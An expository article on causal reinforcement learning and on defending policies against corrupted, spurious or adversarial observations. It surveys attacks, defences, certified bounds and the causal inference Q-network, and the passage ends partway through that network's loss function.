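# Causal methods for reinforcement learning under corrupted, spurious or adversarial observations

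## How corrupted observations and spurious features mislead a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on what the agent observes. A policy that scores well in training can still fail later because a sensor breaks, an attacker alters the input, or the policy depends on a feature that only happened to accompany success in training.

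Causal inference is the branch of statistics that tries to separate what causes an outcome from what is only correlated with it. Researchers have used its methods to find which parts of an agent's input affect the outcome, and to build policies that depend on those parts. How much this helps depends on the kind of failure, and distinguishing the kinds requires a little formalism.

### States, observations and returns

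The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next.

The agent aims for a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 with γ at 0.99. The reward is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to finish early. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy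 could act perfectly by always taking the action with the largest one.

The agent often does not see the state, although the discussion so far assumes it does. The state is the actual condition of the environment, while the observation is what the agent receives. In Murphy's maze example, the agent sees only what is in front of it, sensor noise may corrupt that view, and the same view of a door can occur in several places that call for different actions.

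Interference is narrower than partial observability. It covers any corruption of the observation that leaves the true state unchanged. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) model it in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than sixty test tasks. A "disruptor" turns the true state s into a false state s̃, and the policy chooses its action based on s̃. The next state and the reward still depend on the true s, so a car can hit a lorry that its camera missed.

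### Causes, confounders and interventions

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and noise. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines the model by four parts: background variables that the model leaves unexplained, variables that it explains, a function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Reinforcement learning fits this form easily because the next state is a function of the current state, the action and noise.

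To intervene on X is to set it from outside, written do(x). In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl defines this operation as deleting the equation that normally produces X, putting the constant x in its place and leaving every other equation as it was. Leaving the other equations unchanged assumes that each real mechanism keeps working when another one changes, an assumption Pearl calls autonomy. Giving an agent a new policy is the same kind of operation, which Bareinboim and colleagues treat as replacing the rule that previously set the action.

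Observing that X has a value and setting X to that value can lead to opposite conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, where age runs evenly from 0 to 1 and physicians give treatment A to patients above 0.8 and treatment B to everyone else. If A cures every patient younger than 0.4 and B cures every patient younger than 0.3, then giving everyone A would cure 40% of patients and giving everyone B would cure 30%. But in the clinic's records, A has a cure rate of 0%, because only the oldest patients received it, and B has a cure rate of 37.5%. Age is a confounder here, meaning a variable that influences two others, in this case treatment and recovery, and so makes them correlate. If the records omit age, it is a hidden confounder.

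Confounders can also link two features of the state. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, take the case of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness does not cause traffic, nor traffic brightness. Both follow from the sun and from people's habits, which the car does not observe. With "hour" standing in for those common causes, a small graph of the situation looks like this:

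brightness ← hour → traffic → reward ← speed

Reward depends on the combination of traffic and speed, because driving fast in heavy traffic risks a collision and driving slowly on an empty road wastes time. Traffic is therefore a causal feature, meaning that it affects reward. Brightness is a spurious feature because it only correlates with reward. Shining a lamp into the camera, for example, would not change the amount of traffic on the road.

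Pearl's back-door criterion tests whether a causal effect can be measured from records alone. To find the effect of X on Y, it requires a set of variables to hold constant. The set must contain nothing that X influences, and it must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. These back-door paths carry the spurious part of the association. Holding a variable constant blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that variable. Such a path is already blocked, and holding the variable constant opens it. For example, Pearl describes two independently tossed coins that become related once a witness reports that at least one of them shows tails.

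The driving graph has a single back-door path from brightness to reward, through hour and traffic. Holding either variable constant closes the path, so an engineer who never recorded the hour can use traffic instead. Among moments with the same speed and equally heavy traffic, brightness has no association with reward, which is correct because brightness has no effect on reward at a given speed. However, the back-door criterion requires a graph, and the graph rests on assumptions. Pearl acknowledges that no single causal assumption can be tested on its own with observational data, although a whole graph of them often has implications that data can refute.

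### Four problems

Researchers use the term "robustness" when discussing faults, attacks, shifts and misleading records, though these problems differ in what changes and who changes it.

| Problem | What changes | Who or what changes it | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor fault | The observation | Chance: noise, delay, breakage | The true state and the workings of the environment |
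| Adversarial perturbation | The observation | An attacker who wants the reward to fall | The true state and the workings of the environment |
| Shifted correlation | How often two features occur together | The environment, through a common cause | The accuracy of the readings and the effect of each causal feature |
| Hidden confounder in recorded data | Perhaps nothing; the records mislead from the start | Whoever took the recorded actions, on information the record lacks | The environment |

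Even small random errors in observations can make a policy perform much worse. Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observed state of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The performance of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, fell quickly as the noise increased, and it fell most when the noise appeared only after training. Training with noise therefore helps somewhat, at least when that noise resembles what the policy encounters later.

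An attacker can do more harm with corruption of the same size by choosing its direction. In another of their experiments a language model received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and then produced false readings for Ant, a four-legged simulated robot. The disturbances stayed within the same range as a comparison run with uniform noise, and they cost PPO more of its reward. Attacking every 100 steps also hurt more than attacking every 500. (Formal attack models cap the change to each observation with a perturbation budget, written epsilon.)

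Earlier studies of image classifiers showed that small, well-chosen changes to an input can produce a wrong label. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, explains why the problem is harder in reinforcement learning. A false observation changes the action, which changes the states that follow, so the damage to the return accumulates. An attacker may need to corrupt only a few well-timed frames. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such attacks also transfer between learning algorithms, which suggests that keeping the algorithm secret offers little protection.

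When a correlation shifts, a policy can fail even if every observation is accurate. Suppose a self-driving car has met heavy traffic only in daylight, and a concert then fills the roads at midnight. The car is unprepared for that combination. Defences against noise may not help here. Ding and colleagues point out that robust reinforcement learning usually prepares for all small deviations from the training environment, a uniform ball around it. Heavy traffic at night is a large deviation in one particular direction. A ball wide enough to contain it would also contain many situations that never arise, and a policy prepared for all of them would be too conservative to be useful.

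Hidden confounding in recorded data can mislead a policy even when nothing changes between training and use. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020) studies this problem in sequences of decisions, where the recorded action depends on a confounder that also affects the reward. Such records are abundant in driving and medicine, where experiments are restricted. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes confounding from partial observation of the state. An agent with a partial view lacks information, but its actions undoubtedly cause what follows. Confounding puts that causal link in doubt, since the confounder may have produced both the action and the good result.

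Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that an agent learning from its own actions mostly escapes this last problem. They say conditional probabilities are already causal in that setting, so causal modelling has the most to offer when an agent learns offline from the experience of others. That seems right about the effects of actions in the environment where the agent learns, but it doesn't address correlations that change outside that environment. In a city where traffic always coincides with daylight, a car could learn exactly what braking does from its own driving and still learn a policy that brakes in response to sunlight.

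### The car that brakes for daylight

Suppose traffic is heavy half the time, and the car should slow down when it is heavy and keep its speed otherwise. In 95% of training steps, the scene is either bright with heavy traffic or dark with light traffic. One policy slows whenever it is bright, and another slows whenever the traffic reading is "heavy", which we assume for now is always correct.

| Situation | Brightness policy is right | Traffic policy is right |
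|---|---|---|
| Training | 95% of steps | 100% |
| The correlation reverses (agreement in 5% of steps) | 5% | 100% |
| Training correlation, but an attacker flips the traffic reading | 95% | 0% |

Training can yield the brightness policy even though the traffic policy earns more, because the advantage is only five steps in a hundred and brightness is far easier to extract from an image than a vehicle count. If the traffic detector errs in 10% of training steps, brightness becomes the more reliable cue, correct in 95 steps out of 100, compared with 90 for the detector. A learner that weighed both cues perfectly would then follow brightness whenever they disagreed, and nothing in the training reward would indicate that this was a mistake.

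da Costa Cunha and colleagues ran an experiment of this shape on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for a maximum score of 500. To the four physical measurements they added eight features that encoded the best action during training and turned into noise in the test. PPO with all twelve inputs scored between 416 and 490 in training, across three versions of the task, and between 14 and 23 in the test. A policy that received only the physical measurements scored about the same in both: 500, 487 and, with a heavier pole, 346. The last figure is well short of the 490 that the shortcut earned in training, so leaving out a spurious feature can have a price while the correlation lasts. The experimenters also picked the right inputs by hand. Their result demonstrates what it is worth to know the causal features, and leaves open how an agent would find them.

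Advocates of causal features tend to overlook the case in the bottom row of the table. Relying on traffic protects the car when the correlation between traffic and brightness shifts, but not when the traffic reading itself is false. It also makes that reading an obvious target for an attacker.

The spurious cue can help when a sensor fails. If the traffic sensor goes blank, a car that falls back on brightness is right 95% of the time under the training correlation, while a car without the fallback can only guess. Silent faults are harder to handle, but a majority vote can help. If two traffic sensors each err independently in 10% of steps, a car that follows the majority of the two sensors and brightness is right in about 98% of steps, compared with 90% for one sensor. If the correlation reverses, the same vote is right in only 82% of steps, which is worse than using one sensor.

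Replacing brightness with a third traffic sensor gives 97% accuracy both before and after the reversal, because the new sensor is a redundant measurement of the cause and its readings don't depend on sunlight. If an attacker controls one of the three sensors, the vote is still right in 81% of steps, whereas a car whose only sensor is under the attacker's control would always be wrong. These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. The vote fails if fog blinds all three sensors or an attacker controls them all.

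### Mechanisms that stay fixed

The traffic policy survives the reversal because a predictor built on a mechanism's inputs keeps working if that mechanism stays fixed while other things vary. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) state this precisely in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The distribution of the quantity to predict, Y, given all of its direct causes is the same in every environment, provided that nobody intervenes on Y itself. In symbols, Y = g(causes, noise), where the function g and the noise distribution are the same in every environment and the noise is independent of the causes. In the driving graph, the distribution of reward given traffic and speed is the same at noon, at midnight and on the night of the concert, but the distribution of reward given brightness and speed changes.

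Peters and colleagues warn that an incomplete set of direct causes may fail. Suppose that ice on the road also affects the reward, but the car does not measure it. The relation between traffic and reward may then change from summer to winter, even though traffic is still a cause of the reward.

The same principle can be used to search for causes. The method tests many sets of predictors, keeps those whose relation to the target is stable across environments, and treats as causes only the variables that all the remaining sets share. In data from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of one gene varied more under intervention than in ordinary observation. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, which made the second gene a candidate cause. The search depends on environments that differ. If they are all alike, almost any set of predictors looks stable.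 For example, driving data from a thousand sunny weekdays would not separate the effect of traffic from that of brightness.

Invariance also accounts for the bottom row of the table. The policy never receives traffic itself. It receives a reading, and the reading is an effect of traffic, one more arrow in the graph:

traffic → reading

The sensor reading does not cause the reward. It can stand in for traffic only while the equation that produces it from the traffic stays fixed, and a broken sensor or an attacker changes that equation. The policy then fails even though the road and the reward work as before.

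## Norm-bounded attacks and the defences that use no causal model

Most researchers who defend agents against corrupted observations set a limit on how far an observation may differ from the true value, then train a policy to handle the worst case within that limit. They do not model what causes the error. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual formal setting, the state-adversarial Markov decision process.

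The setting adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set B(s), for each true state s, of false states that an attacker may show the agent. B(s) is usually the ball of all states within a distance ε of s, where ε is the perturbation budget. Distance is most often measured by the ℓ∞ norm, so the attacker may change every number in the observation at once, each by at most ε.

At each step the attacker picks a false state ŝ from B(s), and the policy chooses an action a with probability π(a|ŝ). The reward and the next state still depend on the true state s. The budget limits the size of each change but not the number of changes.

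### How an attacker chooses the false observation

The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), comes from research on image classifiers. The attacker picks a quantity L to raise, such as the estimated harm from the action the policy would take. It computes how L responds to each number in the observation and moves every number by the full ε in the direction that raises L:

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛL)

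Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. It recomputes the gradient after each one and moves the result back into the ball if it falls outside.

Both methods depend on a good choice of L, and the obvious choices are poor measures of long-term harm. The "critic" attack lowers the agent's estimate of future reward, but that estimate may be wrong for observations the agent did not see in training. The "maximal action difference" attack changes the action as much as it can, but a small change beside a cliff may do more harm than a large one on an open road.

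An attacker who wants the lowest possible return has to plan ahead. If the policy is fixed, this planning is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, as Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved. From the attacker's side the policy is just part of the environment. The attacker's state is s, its action is the false state ŝ, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The next state follows the rule

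p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

which depends only on s and ŝ. The problem is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is the worst attack within the budget.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned the proof into a practical attack by training a second agent as the attacker. The method needs to run the policy many times but doesn't need its gradients. They tested it on simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, with a budget of 0.15, an undefended PPO policy scored 7,117 without an attack and 5,486 under random noise. The critic attack did less damage than the noise, leaving the score at 5,761. Maximal action difference reduced it to 1,836, and Robust Sarsa, which first trains a separate value estimate for the policy under attack, reduced it to 489. The learned attacker made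 the robot run backwards, which brought the score down to −660.

A learned attacker works poorly on large observations because it must output a change for every number in them. PA-AD, a later attack, uses a learned part only to choose which action the agent should be tricked into, then uses an FGSM step to search for a false observation that produces this action.

### Why there may be no best policy to defend with

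The attacker's problem always has a solution if the policy is fixed, but the defender's may not. Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, and never leaves the one it starts in. The left lever gives a reward of 1 per step in A, and the right lever gives the same reward in B. The attacker can make either state look like the other.

Let p be the probability that the agent pulls left when it sees A, and q the probability that it pulls left when it sees B. In state A the attacker shows whichever label makes the agent less likely to pull left, so the agent earns min(p, q) per step. In state B it earns 1 − max(p, q). Always pulling left therefore earns 1 per step from A and 0 from B, and always pulling right does the reverse, so no policy is optimal from both starting states. Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a three-state example to prove that an agent under this kind of attack may have no policy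 that is optimal from every starting state.

An agent that remembered its past rewards could work out which state the machine was in. Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed the value of memory in a small grid with a target and some traps, where the attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell. The attack repeatedly drove the agent into a trap, even though the agent used an exact table and so had no neural network error. But a fixed attacker is equivalent to a sensor with consistent errors, and an agent can learn to correct for them using its past observations and actions. A standard planning program found a policy with eight internal memory states that earned close to the full reward.

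*On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) builds on a different approach, which restricts B(s) to false states that do not change the best action. Under this restriction, an optimal robust policy exists and is also the optimal policy when there is no attack.

The restriction seems reasonable for faint noise on a camera image, which rarely changes what a driver should do. But it excludes the lever machine and the attacker who changes the car's traffic reading from heavy to light. The theorem therefore does not cover cases where the sensor for a causal feature reports false values.

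### Smoothing the policy

If small changes to the observation barely change the action, an attacker with a small budget can't do much. Zhang and colleagues (2020) made this precise with a bound. For a policy π, the return that the worst attacker can take away, from any starting state, is at most

2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R_max · D

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. D is the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) over all states and permitted false states, or roughly how much probability an attacker can move from one set of actions to another.

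The bound is very loose. With γ at 0.99, the factor multiplying D is about 19,800 times R_max, while two policies' returns can differ by at most 200 times R_max. The bound is therefore smaller than the largest possible loss only if the attacker can move less than about 1% of the probability. It is useful for showing what to reduce in training.

The resulting defence adds a penalty to the normal training loss:

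κ · max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

For each state in the training batch, the algorithm searches the ball for the false observation that changes the action distribution most. It then adjusts the network to shrink that change, with κ setting the penalty's weight. The distance D in the penalty need not be total variation, and implementations often use measures that are easier to optimise. The search can use either noisy gradient steps or convex relaxation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs.

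In the 2021 tests on HalfCheetah, smoothed PPO scored 3,028 under the strongest of six attacks, while plain PPO scored −660. Without an attack, smoothed PPO scored 3,632, about half of plain PPO's 7,117.

Smoothing also does not teach the agent to avoid situations where a small error is fatal. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two routes home, one of which passes right beside a bomb. Both routes are safe if the agent sees correctly, but on the route beside the bomb even a tiny error in the action is fatal, and no realistic amount of smoothing removes every tiny error. Training therefore has to account for what happens after an error, so that the agent learns to prefer the other route.

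### Training against a learned attacker

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) trains the agent against an attacker that plans ahead. Zhang and colleagues (2021) hold the agent fixed while the attacker learns to lower its reward, then hold the attacker fixed while the agent learns to earn reward despite the false observations, and repeat. They also give some agents an LSTM, a network with memory, for the reason the grid example suggests.

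Each score is from the agent with median robustness among 21 trained for that setup. On HalfCheetah, ATLA without memory scored 5,417 unattacked and 2,170 under the strongest attack. ATLA with memory and the smoothing penalty scored 6,157 and 4,806, both higher than with smoothing alone. Memory by itself did not help, as an LSTM agent with ordinary training fell to −886.

Ant was harder than HalfCheetah, with 111 numbers in its state instead of 17. Under attack, ATLA alone scored 33, smoothing alone scored 2,511, and the two combined with memory scored 3,765. ATLA alone probably did badly because its attacker must learn to perturb all 111 numbers, and an agent that trains against a poor attacker learns a poor defence. PA-ATLA, a successor to ATLA, trains the agent against PA-AD instead.

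ATLA prepares an agent only for perturbed observations within the norm ball. Ding and colleagues also tested it under shifted correlations, which its perturbation budget was not designed to cover.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training a second agent is expensive, and Liang and colleagues tried to avoid it with a method called WocaR. It begins by finding, for each state, the set A_adv(s) of actions that some false observation in the ball would make the policy choose. Convex relaxation gives a slightly larger set that is sure to contain all of them. A second value network then learns the return under the worst attack from the rule

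Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the policy would normally brake, with a future value of 10. An attacker could make it swerve instead, with a future value of 2. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the ordinary estimate of the action's value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while WocaR's worst-case estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The policy learns to favour actions for which both estimates are high, so it avoids states where an attack could do serious damage. WocaR also applies the smoothing penalty, with more weight on states where a bad action would reduce the return more.

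Liang and colleagues proved that applying the rule repeatedly converges to the true worst-case value. The guarantee does not carry over to the trained agent, because a neural network approximates that value from limited data. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, they reported that WocaR earned 20% more reward than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with about half the training samples and half the running time. The WocaR robot lowered its body, while the PA-ATLA robot had learned to hop on one leg, which may mean that it had adapted to one particular attacker.

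CAR-DQN (2024) trains a deep Q-network (DQN) to reduce an approximation of its largest Q-value error. A DQN estimates the value of each action, called its Q-value, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary training reduces the average error of these estimates, which can leave large errors in a few rarely visited states, and an attacker needs only one such state within reach. The method's justification relies on the theory that Li and colleagues use, in which false observations never change the best action.

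### Cleaning the observation

Another defence leaves the policy unchanged and uses a diffusion model to repair the input. The defender trains the model on clean observations to reverse the gradual addition of noise, so that it can turn a noisy image into one that resembles its training examples. When a suspect observation arrives, the defender adds enough random noise to mask a small perturbation, uses the model to remove the noise, and passes the result to the policy.

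Such a model restores a typical observation, which may differ from the true one. If the attacker's image already looks normal, the model is unlikely to correct it. SHIFT, a recent attack, uses diffusion to generate such images. The cleaning can also erase something real but rare, such as an obstacle that never appeared in the training data.

### Testing with attacks made for the defence

Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked an undefended PPO policy on Walker2d. It scored 4,589 under the critic attack but only 914 under the Robust Sarsa attack, so testing with the critic attack alone would have made the policy look robust.

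Training on the weak attack does not protect an agent against the strongest one either. In the 2021 tests on Hopper, a one-legged robot, an agent trained against critic attacks scored 291 under the strongest attack, while PPO with no defence scored 636.

A fair test of a defence uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. If the defence cleans observations with a diffusion model, for instance, the attacker should search for observations that still mislead the policy after cleaning. A defence can also flatten the gradients that FGSM and PGD use to find harmful observations without removing the observations themselves, and a learned attacker may still find them.

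Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, show that even learned attackers need tuning for each target. They trained 432 versions of PA-AD with different settings against six defences and selected the strongest 5% for each defence. These sets overlapped very little, so an attacker that is highly effective against one defence may be harmless against another. Earlier studies had used between 30 and about 200 learned attackers per agent. Andam and colleagues used 2,328, which took roughly 8,300 hours of processor time for each robot.

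The table gives their results as the score without an attack, followed by the score under the most damaging attacker. Of the methods in the table, Radial trains on an upper bound of the loss under perturbation. Advis, their own method, estimates the return under attack from trajectories already collected in training, by giving more weight to actions that an attacker would make more likely.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
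|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

The older defences look much weaker here than in the papers that introduced them, probably only partly because the attacks are tougher. Andam and colleagues trained each method on its own, whereas earlier work often added the smoothing penalty to the other methods, and ATLA had needed that penalty to do well. They also found errors in the published code, including a part of WocaR that its paper describes but the code leaves out.

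The worst score can also depend on a few attackers. On Walker2d, Advis beats the smoothing penalty when scores are averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but loses when they are averaged over more.

Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, tested WocaR against only four kinds of attack and found a much smaller loss. On HalfCheetah with the same budget of 0.15, its discounted return fell from 331 to 301 at worst, a loss of 9%, compared with a total collapse in the other study. They trained their own agents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attacks, but the difference is a good reason to distrust tests that use only a few kinds of attack.

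### The price in ordinary return

Robust policies often have lower returns when there is no attack. Li and colleagues compared ordinary policy training with training against the strongest attacker on four robots. Without an attack, the robust policy's return was lower than the ordinary policy's by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 68% on Ant and 72% on HalfCheetah. Under the worst attack, the robust policy did much better, with a return of 1,648 compared with −3,107 on Ant and 1,079 compared with −213 on HalfCheetah.

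Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an attacker strikes some fraction of episodes at full strength and leaves the rest alone. On those figures, the robust policy has the higher average return only if that fraction exceeds about 44% on Ant or 74% on HalfCheetah. Few real systems face attacks that often, but average return is the wrong measure if one bad episode can kill someone.

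The loss is surprising given the theory that Li and colleagues start from, in which the best policy and the best robust policy are the same. They attribute it to gradient-based training, which stops at a policy that no small change improves, even if a better one exists. According to their analysis, training against the strongest attacker creates many more of these stopping points, at policies that are hard to harm but earn little reward. For example, a robot that barely runs has little speed for an attacker to take away. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training so that the agent can get past such points, and it outperformed standard robust training in their experiments.

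Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also weaken the attacker, but they do it state by state. They describe an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. In open country it can recover from a badly corrupted observation, but on the bridge the same corruption makes crossing impossible, and an agent that never gets across learns nothing from trying. So they limit the attack in each state to one that leaves a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case and the normal value within reach:

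Q_attacked ≥ Q_worst + α · (Q_normal − Q_worst)

Agents trained with intermediate values of α withstood a wide range of perturbation sizes and kept their normal performance. They did better than agents trained with one fixed budget or with random budgets. This suggests that some of the conflict between return and robustness comes from training with attacks that are too strong in the wrong places.

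### Certified lower bounds

Testing can show that a policy is weak, but it can't rule out a stronger attack that nobody has tried. A certificate is a proof that the return will not fall below a given value, whatever the attacker does within the budget.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews CARRL, an early method that computes a guaranteed minimum Q-value for each action over the norm ball and takes the action with the highest minimum. This protects the current decision, but the Q-values don't account for later attacks.

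Certificates for the whole return mostly rely on smoothing of a different kind from the training penalty. The agent adds random Gaussian noise to each observation before the policy sees it. An attacker's change then only moves the centre of a wide cloud of possible inputs, so the probability of any outcome can change by only a limited amount. Suppose that a policy reaches a certain return with probability p when nobody attacks. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ε is the attacker's ℓ2 budget for the whole episode, the probability under attack is at least

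Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time will still succeed at least 74% of the time if ε equals σ, and at least 36% if ε is twice σ. More noise gives a stronger guarantee, but it also makes the policy worse at its job.

The budget in this formula covers the whole episode, whereas the ball in the state-adversarial process limits each step separately. An attacker who makes a change of the same ℓ2 size at each of 1,000 steps uses about 32 times that size in total, so a certificate with a seemingly large budget can cover only very small changes when they persist throughout the episode. The certificate also applies to the policy with noise added, not the original policy.

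Li, Panda and Xiang extend certificates to risk-averse agents, whose objective penalises variation in return as well as a low average. They find that training with some risk aversion usually raises the certified bound, especially for large budgets. Too much lowers it again, because the policy becomes so cautious that it earns little even without an attack.

### Budgets that vary between sensors

A single ε sets the same error limit for every number in an observation, even when the numbers measure different things. Chen and colleagues added a constant error to one number at a time in the observations of a PPO policy on Hopper, which scored 3,548 without errors. With an error of 0.4 in the torso's angle, the policy scored 3,584, but with the same error in the torso's angular velocity, it scored only 415. A robustness score for ε = 0.4 therefore mixes errors that barely affect the policy with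 errors that ruin its performance.

With PD-NUUS, the evaluator states how much discounted return the policy may lose, and the method looks for the largest set of observation errors that stays within that loss. It gives each number in the observation its own limit and recomputes the limits in every state, since a robot about to fall tolerates less error than one standing firmly. The calculation relies on local approximations, and the actual loss stayed within the tolerance in 77% of 48 tests. Some of the misses were large, such as ATLA's loss of 128 on Hopper with a tolerance of 40.

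These limits show which inputs a policy is sensitive to, not which inputs affect the reward. The car that brakes for daylight would get a tight limit on brightness. If an engineer responded by protecting the light sensor, the policy would be harder to attack but just as unprepared for heavy traffic at midnight.

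## The causal inference Q-network, trained with labelled interference

When a camera goes black, its image changes by far more than any small perturbation budget allows, so a defence that assumes norm-bounded perturbations offers no guarantee. In *Training a Resilient Q-network against Observational Interference*, Yang, Hung and colleagues (2022) tried to handle such faults by teaching the agent to recognise them. They trained it on a mixture of clean and corrupted observations, each labelled as one or the other. After training, the agent no longer receives the labels and has to predict them.

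The causal inference Q-network (CIQ) adapts its design from networks that estimate the effects of medical treatments, with corruption of the observations as the treatment.

### Interference with a label

Let xₜ be the observation that the environment produces at step t. The agent receives

x′ₜ = iₜ · I(xₜ) + (1 − iₜ) · xₜ

where the function I corrupts an observation and iₜ is the interference label. If the label is 1, the agent gets the corrupted version I(xₜ), and if it is 0, the agent gets xₜ itself. A weighted coin sets the label at each step, regardless of what is going on in the environment. With an interference probability of 20%, the agent receives a corrupted observation about one time in five.

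Yang and colleagues used four types of interference:

| Type | What the agent receives | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | xₜ plus random noise | A noisy sensor |
| Adversarial perturbation | xₜ plus an FGSM step of size ε | An attacker |
| Black-out | Zeros | An overheated or disconnected sensor |
| Frozen frame | The previous observation, xₜ₋₁ | A slow data link |

The Gaussian noise has the same variance as all the recorded states, so it accounts for roughly half of the variation in a corrupted reading. The published formula for adversarial interference contains an error, because it moves the observation in the direction that raises the Q-value of the best action, which would help the agent. The accompanying text describes an attack on the training loss, which is presumably what the experiments used.

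The agent bases each decision on its last few observations. On Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, it stacks four of them, according to *Causal Inference Q-Network* (2021), an earlier version of the paper. One corrupted frame therefore stays in the agent's input for four steps, but when the newest frame is black, the agent often still has three good ones.

Labels are easy to get in a simulator, because the program that adds the interference can record when it did so. They are much harder to get from a real machine, where someone would have to work out afterwards which readings were wrong.

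### The causal graph

The graph has one hidden variable, zₜ, which contains the true state and the labels of the last few steps. Arrows run from zₜ to the three other variables:

zₜ → interfered observations
zₜ → interference label
zₜ → Q-values

Yang and colleagues call zₜ a hidden confounder because it influences both what the agent observes and the value of its actions. The agent needs to infer the Q-values from the interfered observations. They argue that learning this relation directly uses training data inefficiently. Given the labels, the agent can instead learn how all four variables are related, then infer the likely state and label from what it observes.

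### One encoder and two value heads

CIQ is a deep Q-network (DQN) with some added parts. It calculates its Q-values in four steps.

1. An encoder network turns the newest observation into a short list of numbers, z̃ₜ, meant to approximate the hidden variable.
2. A label predictor reads z̃ₜ and estimates the probability that the observation is corrupted.
3. The agent joins the encodings and predicted labels of the last few steps into one list, which Yang and colleagues call the causal inference state.
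4. One of two further networks, known as heads, reads that list and outputs the Q-values. One head handles corrupted observations and the other handles clean ones.

In training, the true label chooses the head. In testing, the predicted label chooses it.

Suppose the camera goes black just as the car ahead brakes. The label predictor was trained on many black frames and gives a probability of corruption close to 1, so the agent switches to the head for corrupted observations. That head was trained only on steps where the newest frame was corrupted, so it can learn to ignore that frame and estimate the other car's position from the previous three. If the predictor wrongly labels the frame as clean, the agent will use the other head, which treats the black image as a real view of the road.

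The switch comes from TARNet, a 2017 network for estimating what a treatment does to a particular patient. TARNet processes every patient's data in shared layers, then uses one head to predict the outcome with treatment and another to predict it without. Each patient's record trains only the head that matches whether the patient was treated. Separate heads prevent the network from learning to ignore the treatment, which might happen if the treatment were just one of hundreds of inputs. CEVAE, from the same year, adds hidden variables to this design and infers them from imperfect measurements, such as a patient's general health from a few test results.

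TARNet and CEVAE run both heads for the same patient, because the treatment effect is the difference between the two predictions. CIQ instead selects one head and uses only that head's output to choose an action.

### The training loss and its misprinted sign

The loss has three terms:

L = i · L_DQN(corrupted head) + (1 − i) · L_DQN(clean head) + λ · L_label

L_DQN is the usual deep Q-network error, the gap between the network's estimate for an action and the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Since i is either 0 or 1, each training step updates the encoder but only one head. Yang and colleagues set λ, the weight of the label term, to 1.

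L_label should be the cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong probability:

−[ i · log p + (1 − i) · log(1 − p) ]

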